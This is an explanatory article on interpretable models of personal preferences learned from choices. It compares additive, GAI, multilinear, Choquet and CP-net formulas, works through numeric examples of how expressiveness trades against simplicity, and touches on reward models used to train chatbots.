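# Interpretable models of a person's values learned from choices: expressiveness against simplicity

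## What a preference model is, and why richness and simplicity pull apart

A preference model is a formula or program that predicts which of several options a person would choose. Researchers and companies fit such models to records of past choices, and use them to recommend products, study how people decide, help allocate donated kidneys and train chatbots. People often read a fitted model as a description of what someone values, concluding, for example, that a person cares about money because the model puts a large weight on pay. For this to be accurate, the model has to be rich enough to represent the person's actual preferences, including cases where the worth of one thing depends on how much there is of another. It also has to be simple enough to fit using one person's choices and for a reader to check, and these demands often conflict with the need for richness.

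### Attributes, utilities and the additive model

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs. Job A pays $3,000 a month with 25 days of holiday a year, and job B pays $3,600 with 15 days. Pay and holidays are the attributes, the ways the options differ. A record that the person chose A over B is a pairwise comparison. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers.

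An additive model scores each attribute separately and adds the scores, usually after multiplying each by a weight:

u(x) = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute, f₁ turns that level into a score, and w₁ is the weight. Suppose the pay score rises in a straight line from 0 at $2,000 to 1 at $4,000, and the holiday score from 0 at 10 days to 1 at 30. Job A then scores 0.5 on pay and 0.75 on holidays, and job B scores 0.8 and 0.25. With a weight of 5 on each attribute, A totals 2.5 + 3.75 = 6.25 and B totals 4 + 1.25 = 5.25, so A ranks higher. For someone with a weight of 8 on pay and 2 on holidays, A totals 5.5 and B totals 6.9, so B ranks higher.

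People do not always answer the same question the same way, so most models predict a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model this depends on the difference between the two utilities through an S-shaped curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The person with equal weights has a utility difference of 1, so their probability of choosing job A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The pay-minded person has a difference of −1.4 and chooses job A about 20% of the time. Adding 100 to both utilities changes neither probability, so a utility of 6.25 means nothing by itself. To fit the model, an analyst adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on differences in score.

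*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; a single number for each option captures the preference; only the difference between those numbers matters; and each comparison is independent of the others, whoever makes it. Real data often violate these assumptions.

### Reward models and embeddings

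When the options are texts, there is no predefined list of attributes. A neural network represents a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers computed from the words. A reward model is a preference model, usually a neural network, whose score developers use to train an AI system. In the common design, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, and one extra layer turns the embedding into a score.

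To train a chatbot with a reward model, developers first have people compare pairs of answers. They then fit the reward model to those comparisons, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Lambert calls the score a "proxy objective" because it stands in for what people want.

That extra layer is itself an additive model. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the products, just as the job formula does with pay and holidays. Unlike pay and holidays, though, the individual numbers in an embedding have no familiar meaning, and the network has already mixed many properties of the text together before the adding starts. A reward model can therefore be unreadable even when its final formula is very simple.

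### A preference that no weighted average can represent

With named attributes the additive model is easy to read, but it rules out some quite ordinary preferences. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023), in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, give a small example. Fix each attribute's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider three jobs: (0.5, 0.5), with middling pay and middling holidays; (1, 0), with the best pay and the worst holidays; and (0, 1), the reverse. Plenty of people would take the balanced job over either extreme. For a weighted average to agree, its weights must satisfy both

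0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ > w₁

0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ > w₂

Adding the two lines gives w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + w₂, which is impossible, so no weights satisfy both. Collecting more choices from the person will not help.

Adding an interaction does help, because it makes the worth of one attribute depend on the level of another. If each attribute has a weight of 0.4 and the model adds 0.2 times the smaller of the two scores, the balanced job gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Each extreme job gets 0.4, because its smaller score is 0. Other interaction formulas would also work. For example, multiplying the two scores instead of taking the smaller gives the balanced job 0.45 and each extreme job 0.4.

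The drawback is that the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes. As Herin and colleagues point out, any group of two or more attributes could have its own bonus or penalty, so n attributes have 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups. Two attributes have one such group, ten have 1,013, and twenty have more than a million.

### Curvature can look like interaction

The impossibility holds only because the example fixed the scores in advance. If returns diminish, the first few days of holiday are worth more than the last few, and the same is true of pay. Taking the square root of each score is one way to model this. With equal weights of 0.5, the balanced job then gets about 0.71 and each extreme job gets 0.5. This model favours balance even though it is purely additive, so a preference for balanced options doesn't prove that there is an interaction.

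The two explanations predict different values for a pay rise. In the square-root model, moving from the worst pay to the best adds 0.5 whatever the holidays are. In the model with the bonus, the same rise adds 0.4 with the worst holidays and 0.6 with the best. An analyst could distinguish the two models by using a third attribute that interacts with neither pay nor holidays, perhaps the commute. The analyst would ask how much extra travel the person would accept for the rise, once with few holidays and once with many. If the answer is the same both times, curvature is enough to explain the choices.

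The usual test for an interaction assumes straight-line effects and adds a product term. *Interacting With Curves*, an article on methods in psychology, finds that when the true effects are curved, this test can indicate a nonexistent interaction every time in realistic situations, and can get the direction of an effect wrong.

Learning the curves and the interactions together is harder than learning either alone. Herin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the analyst already knows the single-attribute scores. But those scores have meaning only through the formula that combines them, as *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) observes, and the analyst has not yet found that formula.

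*Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2016) shows that in an additive model, one can double a weight and halve the corresponding score without changing any prediction. If the pay scale in the job example ran from $2,000 to $6,000, every pay score would halve and the weight on pay would have to rise from 5 to 10. The person would be the same, but a reader would now think they cared twice as much about pay as about holidays.

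Timonin examines a published analysis of TripAdvisor reviews that used the stars travellers gave to infer how much different groups cared about price, location and other attributes. Its conclusions assume that a star for location is worth the same as a star for cleanliness, for which there is little evidence. This doesn't matter for predicting ratings, but it matters a great deal for saying what is important to whom. When attributes interact strongly enough, the choices determine how the scales relate to each other, so the weights are no longer arbitrary.

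### Three meanings of "simple"

Calling a model simple can mean that it has few parameters (the numbers adjusted during fitting), that it can be fitted from few choices, or that a person can read it easily. These properties often go together, but not always.

Counting parameters is the crudest measure of a model's simplicity. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), which concerns models of brain data, notes that a straight-line model and a curved one can have the same number of parameters even though the curved one can often represent far more. The count also doesn't distinguish a model that puts weight on a few of 500 features from one that uses them all. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) fits any dataset with a single parameter, which may be tens of thousands of digits long, but the resulting model has learned nothing that would help predict the next choice.

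Learning theory has a better measure of how much data a family of models needs, called the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). It is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which the family can match every possible pattern of answers. Ten comparisons have 1,024 possible patterns. If a family can match all of them, a perfect fit to those ten answers is no evidence that the model is right. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) proves that when the VC dimension is finite, we can bound how fast the estimated preference approaches the true one as choices accumulate.

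*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a bound on how many comparisons a weighted-sum model needs to predict a person's new choices. If the person answers without error, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Ten attributes need ten weights, but allowing every possible interaction among them brings the total to 1,023 and raises the bound about a hundredfold. Errors increase the number of comparisons needed, because the answer is close to a coin toss when two options are nearly equal in utility. Ge and colleagues prove that with such errors, and without some assumption about which pairs come up, the number can grow exponentially as the analyst demands more accuracy.

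A model can be easy to read in different ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding a whole model, understanding its components and understanding the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same scheme, and calls a model simulatable if a person can take in all of it and work out its output, and decomposable if a person can examine each part separately. The job formula is both, but an additive model with 500 attributes is only decomposable, because nobody could take in all of it at once.

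Making a model readable may not help people use it well or notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when they should have, and seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This casts doubt on the hope that a person will spot the errors in a readable model of their own values.

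*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) rates the interpretability of preference models used in a range of optimisation programs. Gaussian processes, a very flexible way of fitting curves, get a low rating. Additive models and a formula with interactions both get a medium rating, so interactions alone don't lower the rating on this scale. These ratings are specialists' judgements, though, not measurements of what users understood.

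### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose parts a person can read and check directly. The alternative is to keep an opaque model and build a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary.

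An imitation of a model can also match its predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through correlated inputs such as age and criminal history. The same could happen with a reward model. Because detailed answers tend to be long, an imitation might use length to predict scores that really depend on detail.

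Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results led to larger gains because it helped the team find mistakes in the data. Rudin's claim is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful features, such as data on jobs or kidney patients. Embeddings lack such features, so for chatbot answers someone first has to find readable ones.

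### Predicting, describing and valuing

A model can predict someone's choices without describing how the person makes them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses people deciding which patient should receive a kidney. Some consider whether a patient has dependents but not how many. A linear model cannot represent that rule. A neural network may learn to reproduce the choices, but nobody would find the rule by looking at its weights.

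Weights can mislead even when the linear form is correct. Suppose that in every recorded pair, one job has both better pay and longer holidays. Any positive weights will predict every choice, so an analyst cannot learn from the record how the person trades pay against holidays. Ge and colleagues prove that for many sources of data, analysts cannot efficiently recover the weights even from error-free answers, although they can learn to predict new choices from the same source. An analyst who can choose which pairs to ask about can recover the weights.

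A person's choices can only partly show what they value. Someone who ignores the difference between one dependent and four may only be saving effort, and might be dismayed if a hospital adopted the same rule.

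## How formulas represent values that depend on one another

An additive model with curved scores can favour balanced options, so a preference for balance does not prove that two attributes interact. Decision theorists have a test for interaction that curvature does not affect, which uses lotteries (options whose outcome depends on chance).

### The lottery test

Suppose a job's pay and holidays can each be good or bad. An all-or-nothing lottery gives an even chance of a job where both are good or a job where both are bad. A mixed lottery gives an even chance of good pay with bad holidays or bad pay with good holidays. Either way the person has a 50% chance of good pay and a 50% chance of good holidays, and the lotteries differ only in whether the good things come together. If utility is additive, both lotteries have the same expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities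 weighted by their chances:

½[f₁(good) + f₂(good)] + ½[f₁(bad) + f₂(bad)] = ½[f₁(good) + f₂(bad)] + ½[f₁(bad) + f₂(good)]

A person's preferences are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the values of each attribute, taken separately. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) sets out the standard result that this condition holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of single-attribute terms. For example, if utility is f₁(x) + f₂(y), an even chance of (a, b) or (a′, b′) has the same expected utility as an even chance of (a, b′) or (a′, b). Both equal half the sum of f₁(a), f₁(a′), f₂(b) and f₂(b′), whatever the shapes of f₁ and f₂.

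In their example, being both healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. The all-or-nothing lottery has an expected utility of 2.5 and the mixed one 1.5, so the person fails the test. Wealth adds 3 to this person's utility in good health but only 1 in bad health.

A person can fail the lottery test even when an additive model learned from their choices predicts those choices correctly. As Bacchus and Grove note, a utility function over lotteries describes attitudes to risk as well as values, and a choice between two certain outcomes involves no risk. An additive model that gives 2 for health and 1 for wealth produces totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0. These totals rank the four outcomes in the same order as the utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0, which fail the test, so the model correctly predicts every choice between certain outcomes.

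Some choices between options with certain outcomes rule out every additive model. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) describes a school that ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages, and cares most about science. Between two students with 40 in mathematics, it prefers the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. Between two students with 80 in mathematics, it has the opposite preference, because they are already strong enough in science. In an additive model, mathematics adds the same amount to both students' totals in each pair, so it cancels out. The first choice requires physics 90 plus languages 60 to score higher than physics 60 plus languages 90, and the second requires the reverse, so no weights or curves can satisfy both.

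Such cases may be common. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that earlier studies used linear regression to look for additive structure in databases of people's stated utilities and rarely found it. Their own data concern prenatal testing, where five attributes (such as which test the woman has and whether she loses the pregnancy) give 108 possible outcomes. Interviewers could elicit utilities for about ten outcomes an hour, so asking about every outcome would take about eleven hours. Analysts therefore want formulas less strict than the additive model but still much smaller than a full list of utilities.

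### Overlapping groups of attributes

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed one in 1967, now known as generalised additive independence, or GAI. It replaces single attributes with groups, which may overlap:

u(x) = u₁(attributes in group 1) + … + uₘ(attributes in group m)

Fishburn's theorem, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) state it in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, extends the lottery condition to groups of attributes. A person's utility function can be written as a sum of one term per group exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the combinations of levels within each group. GAI is the additive model if every group contains one attribute. If one group contains all the attributes, GAI can represent any utility function but doesn't simplify it.

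Take a job with three attributes: whether the person works mostly at home or in the office, whether the commute is short or long, and whether the day starts late or early. A long commute matters less to someone who seldom makes the trip, and it makes an early start worse. Two groups that share the commute capture this:

| | Short commute | Long commute |
|---|---|---|
| **Place and commute** | | |
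| Home | 4 | 3 |
| Office | 3 | 0 |
| **Start and commute** | | |
| Late | 3 | 2 |
| Early | 2 | 0 |

A home-based job with a long commute and a late start gets 3 + 2 = 5. The same job in the office gets 0 + 2 = 2.

Because no group contains both place and start time, these two must pass the lottery test once the commute is fixed, which an analyst can check. With a long commute, "home and late" or "office and early" averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and "home and early" or "office and late" averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Place and commute fail the test. With a late start, "home and short" or "office and long" averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, while "home and long" or "office and short" averages (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. This person prefers to be sure of either home or a short commute rather than risk getting neither for a chance at both, since each makes the other less necessary.

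Bacchus and Grove prove that one diagram can record all such conditional independences. Each attribute is a point, and a line joins two attributes unless they are additively independent once all the others are fixed. The job example gives a chain from place to commute to start time. But the diagram can miss structure. If three attributes interact only in pairs, {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, all three points are joined, just as they would be if the person had a separate view on every combination of A, B and C. Chajewska and Koller point out that this pairwise utility has none of the usual independence properties, which makes it hard to ask a person about directly.

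The saving grows with the number of attributes and levels. For four attributes with three levels each, a full list has 81 entries, while Chajewska and Koller calculate that the groups {A}, {B, C} and {C, D} need 17 parameters. The number of parameters grows at most linearly with the number of groups, but exponentially with the size of each group. These counts assume that the analyst already knows the groups. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) gives a method for finding them from data.

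### Weights on groups: the multilinear and Choquet models

A GAI model needs a separate table or function for each group of attributes. Two other families of models need only one number per group, because they score each attribute from 0 to 1 and combine the scores in a fixed way.

Let v(S) be the score of an option that is best on every attribute in the group S and worst on all the others. Mathematicians call v a capacity if it runs from 0 for the empty group to 1 for all the attributes, and never falls when the group grows. The Möbius mass m(S) is the part of v(S) that the smaller groups inside S do not account for:

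v(S) = the sum of m(T) over every group T contained in S

For two attributes this gives m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). In the health and wealth example, dividing by 5 gives v = 0.4 for health alone, 0.2 for wealth alone and 1 for both, so the pair has a mass of 0.4. A positive mass is a bonus for having both attributes together, while a negative mass means they partly replace each other, as working from home and a short commute do.

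The multilinear model multiplies the scores within each group, and the Choquet integral (after the mathematician Gustave Choquet) takes the smallest:

Multilinear score = the sum over groups of m(S) × the product of the scores in S

Choquet score = the sum over groups of m(S) × the smallest score in S

Herin and colleagues give an example with three attributes. The single attributes have masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each pair has 0, and the triple has 0.4. For an option with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the single attributes contribute 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.43 in both models. The smallest score is 0.5, so the Choquet model adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and reaches 0.63. The product of the scores is 0.27, so the multilinear model adds 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.108 and reaches 0.538.

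The Choquet score can also be read as a sum of layers. All three attributes reach at least 0.5, and the full group has a value of 1, so the first layer adds 0.5. Attributes 1 and 3 both reach at least 0.6, and v({1, 3}) is 0.4, so the next 0.1 adds 0.04. Only attribute 3 goes higher, to 0.9, and v({3}) is 0.3, so the last 0.3 adds 0.09. The total is again 0.63.

The two formulas assign different values to the same improvement. Raising attribute 1 from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.028 in the multilinear model but only 0.01 in the Choquet model, because the smallest score stays at 0.5. Raising attribute 2, the weakest, from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.042 in the multilinear model and 0.06 in the Choquet model. The Choquet model therefore suits a person who sees the weakest attribute as a bottleneck. But if every attribute of every option is either at its best or at its worst, the smallest score always equals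 the product, so an analyst cannot tell the two models apart from such data alone.

The models also rest on different assumptions. Bacchus and Grove report that the multilinear form follows if, for each attribute, the person's preferences among gambles on that attribute don't depend on the levels of the others. The health and wealth example satisfies this condition because the person always wants the better chance of health. The Choquet model compares scores across attributes to find the smallest, so a pay score of 0.5 has to be as good, in some sense, as a holiday score of 0.5. Grabisch and Labreuche call this requirement a drawback, and GAI models avoid it because each group of attributes has its own table.

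A capacity also limits what both families can represent. Since the capacity v never falls when attributes are added to a group, a better score on one attribute can never make an option worse. That is reasonable for pay, but a person who wants white wine with fish and red wine with meat doesn't rank the wines in a fixed order. A generalized additive independence (GAI) model can represent this preference with a table that gives a value to each combination of wine and food.

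### What a limit to pairs saves and what it rules out

Ten attributes have 1,013 possible interactions, only 45 of which are pairs, and twenty attributes have more than a million, of which 190 are pairs. Analysts therefore often set the mass of every group larger than a pair to zero. A capacity is k-additive if its largest group with a nonzero mass has k attributes, so the weighted average is 1-additive and a model with single attributes and pairs is 2-additive. With ten attributes, a 2-additive model has 55 masses to estimate. Including triples raises this to 175.

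*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, a 2026 paper on a medical model, still defines its formula through Möbius masses with such a limit. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which builds Choquet formulas into a neural network, mentions a second advantage of 2-additive models, which is that each attribute's Shapley value has a simple exact formula. The Shapley value measures an attribute's overall importance by adding its own mass to an equal share of the mass of each group it belongs to. Methods for explaining opaque models usually have to approximate it.

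Herin and colleagues object that the limit on group size rules out some very simple preferences. A bonus for doing well on every attribute needs a mass on the full group of attributes, and so does the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best attributes. They add that interactions among smaller groups cannot approximate either one in a simple way.

The loss can be calculated for deal-breakers. With ten attributes, there are ten possible jobs that are perfect except for one complete failure. In a 2-additive model, each single mass drops out of one of these ten scores, and each pair's mass drops out of two. All the masses add up to 1, and the single masses cannot be negative, so the ten scores add up to at least 8 and average at least 0.8. A steady job that scores 0.7 on every attribute gets 0.7 in the Choquet model. So no 2-additive Choquet model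 with these scores can represent a person who prefers the steady job to any job with one complete failure. The additive model is only slightly worse, because its ten scores average 0.9. Putting all the mass on the full group represents this preference with a single number, giving the steady job 0.7 and each of the others 0.

Grabisch and Labreuche are more positive about models limited to pairwise interactions, citing experiments on multicriteria evaluation in which 2-additive capacities approximated the data almost as well as general ones. This is compatible with the deal-breaker example, since a model can fit well on average and still fail on the few options where a deal-breaker applies. Whether that failure matters depends on how often such options come up and what is at stake when they do.

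*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) measures the loss for pass/fail decisions. An option either meets or misses a standard on each attribute, and a rule specifies which combinations are enough to pass. For up to six attributes, Ersek Uyanık lists every possible rule in which meeting another standard never turns a pass into a fail. For each rule, she finds the simplest capacity that reproduces it when combined with a pass mark.

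| Attributes | Possible rules | Weights are enough | Pairs needed | Triples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 168 | 89.29% | 10.71% | 0% |
| 5 | 7,581 | 43.36% | 56.64% | 0% |
| 6 | 7,828,354 | 3.12% | 95.02% | 1.86% |

Weights on individual subjects cannot reproduce, for example, the rule that a student passes with at least one language and at least one science. If the languages are French and English and the sciences are mathematics and physics, then French with mathematics must reach the pass mark, and so must English with physics, so the four weights add up to at least twice the pass mark. But French with English must fall short, and so must mathematics with physics, so the same four weights add up to less than twice the pass mark, which is a contradiction. A formula that also has terms for pairs of subjects can represent the rule. For example, each subject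 can add 1/3, while having both languages subtracts 1/6 and having both sciences subtracts 1/6. One language and one science then score 2/3 and two subjects of the same kind score 1/2, so a pass mark of 7/12 separates them.

The table counts every logically possible rule once, but people probably use simple rules far more often than complicated ones. So the 3.12% for six attributes doesn't estimate how many people a weighted sum would describe. Ersek Uyanık expects the share of rules that pairs can represent to fall eventually as attributes are added, but seven attributes have about 2.4 trillion rules, too many to check in the same way.

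A formula can also be simpler if it only has to pass or fail options than if it has to score them so that any two can be compared. The rule "pass only if all six standards are met" can be represented with equal weights and a pass mark equal to their total. The 2-additive model failed to represent the same deal-breakers when it had to rank jobs rather than pass or fail them.

Herin and colleagues prefer not to limit group size in advance. Their method penalises every interaction, so only a few keep a nonzero mass, and these may include the group of all attributes.

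### Preferences as conditional statements

People find it hard to state weights, but easier to say things like "if we're having fish, I'd like white wine". A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such statements directly. For each attribute, the person names its parents, the other attributes that affect their preference about it. They then rank the attribute's levels for each combination of the parents' levels. Each ranking holds "all else being equal", so it compares only options that are the same in every other attribute.

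*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dinner where the preferred wine depends on the soup. The person prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three preferences rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. The wine preferences rank the two dinners with the same soup, and the soup preference places fish with red above vegetable with red. The ranking also implies that getting the less preferred soup is worse than getting the wrong wine, which the person never stated. A CP-net always gives a parent attribute, here the soup, priority over the attributes that depend on it, here the wine.

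Some preferences that sound simple need large interactions in a formula. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a person prefers a red shirt if their jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if the colours differ. A CP-net records this in a table with four rows, but a GAI utility whose terms each involve only two garments cannot represent it. In such a utility, the advantage of red over white is the sum of one number that depends on the jacket and another that depends on the trousers. The advantages for the two matching combinations of jacket and trousers must therefore add up to the same total as those for the two mismatched combinations, but the preference requires the first total to be positive and the second negative.

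CP-nets leave out trade-offs. Suppose a person says that more pay is better and more holidays are better, all else being equal. A job with both is best and a job with neither is worst, but these statements aren't enough to tell whether the person would prefer $3,000 a month with 25 days of holiday or $3,600 with 15. An additive model uses weights to make that comparison. Without such weights, a CP-net can describe a person accurately and still make no prediction about many of their choices.

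Even where the statements do settle a comparison, working it out can be slow. Finding the best option is easy if no attribute depends on itself through a loop. One picks the best level of each attribute that has no parents, then works down through the rest, which takes time proportional to the number of attributes. Comparing two given options, however, may require a search through chains of intermediate options. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that with loops allowed it is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

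GAI models have the opposite strengths. Comparing two options takes only a few additions, but finding the best one can require a search. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) combines both strengths by attaching utilities to a CP-net. The utilities add up as in GAI, and each attribute has to matter enough to outweigh any effect it has on the attributes below it. Both tasks are then easy, and the utilities determine the trade-offs. But this condition excludes some preferences. If having both A and B is worth 9, having neither is worth 8, and having A or B alone is worth 1 or 2, the person mainly wants A and B to match. Neither attribute can then be the parent of the other, because the preference about each depends on the other, so the analyst has to merge them into a single attribute with four levels.

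### Terms without a fixed meaning

In *Unstructuring User Preferences*, Domshlak and Joachims (2012) prove that any preference order becomes additive if every combination of attribute levels has its own weight. For ten yes/no attributes, that means up to 59,048 weights, too many for anyone to read. A model with few parameters can also be hard to read, and the two job tables, which have only eight entries between them, show why.

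Adding 2 to both long-commute entries in the place table and subtracting 2 from both in the start table leaves every job's total unchanged, because every job with a long commute uses one entry from each table. But for a person who works at home, the place table now gives 5 for a long commute and 4 for a short one. A reader would conclude that this person enjoys long commutes, although both versions of the tables predict the same behaviour. Braziunas and Boutilier describe utility as flowing between terms through the attributes they share. Infinitely many such versions exist, and data about the person's choices cannot be used to choose between them.

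Braziunas and Boutilier respond with a canonical form, based on Fishburn's work, that fixes one version by convention. The analyst chooses a default option, say an office job with a long commute and an early start. The place table contains the utilities of whole jobs with the default early start. The start table contains the utility of an office job with the given commute and start time, minus the utility of the same job with an early start. The last two columns below give two canonical versions, one for each order of the tables.

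| Entry | Original | Shifted | Canonical, place first | Canonical, start first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, short | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Home, long | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Office, short | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Office, long | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Late, short | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Late, long | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Early, short | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Early, long | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The canonical numbers correspond to questions that a person can answer. With the place table first and an early start, a home job with a long commute has a utility of 3, halfway between the best combination (6) and the worst (0). The person should therefore be indifferent between that job and an even chance of the best or the worst. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier argue that this gives every parameter a clear meaning. Most questions are also short, because in a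 large model a question about one group only has to mention that group and the attributes that share a group with it. Only two questions per group have to describe whole options, to put the groups on a common scale. Short questions help because people have trouble comparing options on more than five or six attributes at once.

Grabisch and Labreuche reply that the canonical terms still have no natural interpretation, since they depend on the order in which the analyst lists the groups. In the job example, the value of a short commute in an office job with an early start is 5, and it appears in whichever table comes first. A term can also change in the opposite direction to the utility. Their example is the utility x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which rises with all three attributes as long as none is negative. With the groups in the order {2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} and a default of zero, the canonical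 term for attributes 1 and 2 is −min(x₁, x₂), which falls as they improve. In the job example, with the place table first, a late start has an entry of 1 with a short commute and 2 with a long one. These entries are the gains from starting late, but a reader who took them for the worth of each combination would again think that the person likes a long commute.

Both sides are partly right, because they are discussing different numbers. The answers to the canonical questions have a definite meaning if the reader knows the default. The terms an analyst builds from those answers are differences between the utilities of whole options, so it is a mistake to read them as likes and dislikes.

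Grabisch and Labreuche offer a different remedy for models made of single attributes and pairs. They prove that if each attribute has a finite number of levels, and moving to a better level never makes an option worse, the utility can always be written so that every term is zero or more and never falls when an attribute improves. The original job tables meet this condition, but the shifted ones don't. The theorem also makes models easier to fit. With ten attributes of five levels each, ensuring that the total never falls takes 78,125,000 constraints, while ensuring that each term never falls takes only 1,840.

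The theorem guarantees that a version with sensible directions exists, but it doesn't determine the sizes of the terms. If we add 1 to both short-commute entries in the original place table and subtract 1 from both in the original start table, all the terms still point the right way, but in the place table a short commute now adds 4 to an office job instead of 3. The proof does not cover triples, or preferences such as those about wine, where neither level is always better.

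A short commute adds less for a home worker than for an office worker, and the difference is the same in every version of the tables. In the original place table, it adds 1 for a home worker and 3 for an office worker, a difference of −2. The shifted table gives −1 − 1 = −2, and the two canonical tables give 3 − 5 = −2 and −2 − 0 = −2. The amounts moved between tables depend only on the commute, so they cancel out when the two gains are compared. The lottery test measures half of this difference, 4.5 − 5.5 = −1. In a GAI model, this difference shows how home working and commuting interact, while the individual entries can be ignored because they change from version to version.

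The Choquet model has a similar problem, even though a capacity has only one set of Möbius masses. Herin and colleagues show that the same model can be written with the largest score in each group instead of the smallest, using different masses. Their three-attribute example then has masses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the single attributes, −0.4 on each pair and 0.4 on the triple. The score at (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) is still 0.63. The original version has three weights and a bonus for doing well on everything, while the new one has a penalty on every pair. The Shapley values are about 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43 in both versions, so they are a safer summary of importance than the masses.

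Using these invariant quantities still requires knowing the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, as we do when a person answers questions about lotteries. Error-free choices between options with certain outcomes reveal only how the person ranks them, and many different utilities can fit the same ranking. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, because it lets an analyst pick a more compact utility. It is a drawback for a reader looking for interactions. In the health and wealth example, utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the first set has an interaction of 2 and the second has none.

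## Learning interactions from comparisons: algorithms tested on known preferences

Many models can fit the same choices, so an algorithm that learns interactions needs a rule for picking one. Researchers usually take the simplest model that fits well enough, though they define "simplest" in different ways. They mostly test their algorithms on simulated people. They write down a utility function, use it to answer comparisons, and check what the algorithm learns from the answers. Nobody can run this check on a real person, whose true utility function is unknown.

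### A price on every interaction

Herin and colleagues turn each comparison into a constraint. If a person chose job A over job B, then A's score should exceed B's by at least a small margin, and any shortfall counts as an error. The algorithm looks for the Möbius masses, adding up to 1, that minimise

total error + λ × (sum of the absolute masses on groups of two or more attributes)

The second term is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty leaves out the masses on single attributes, so it applies to every interaction but not to a weighted average.

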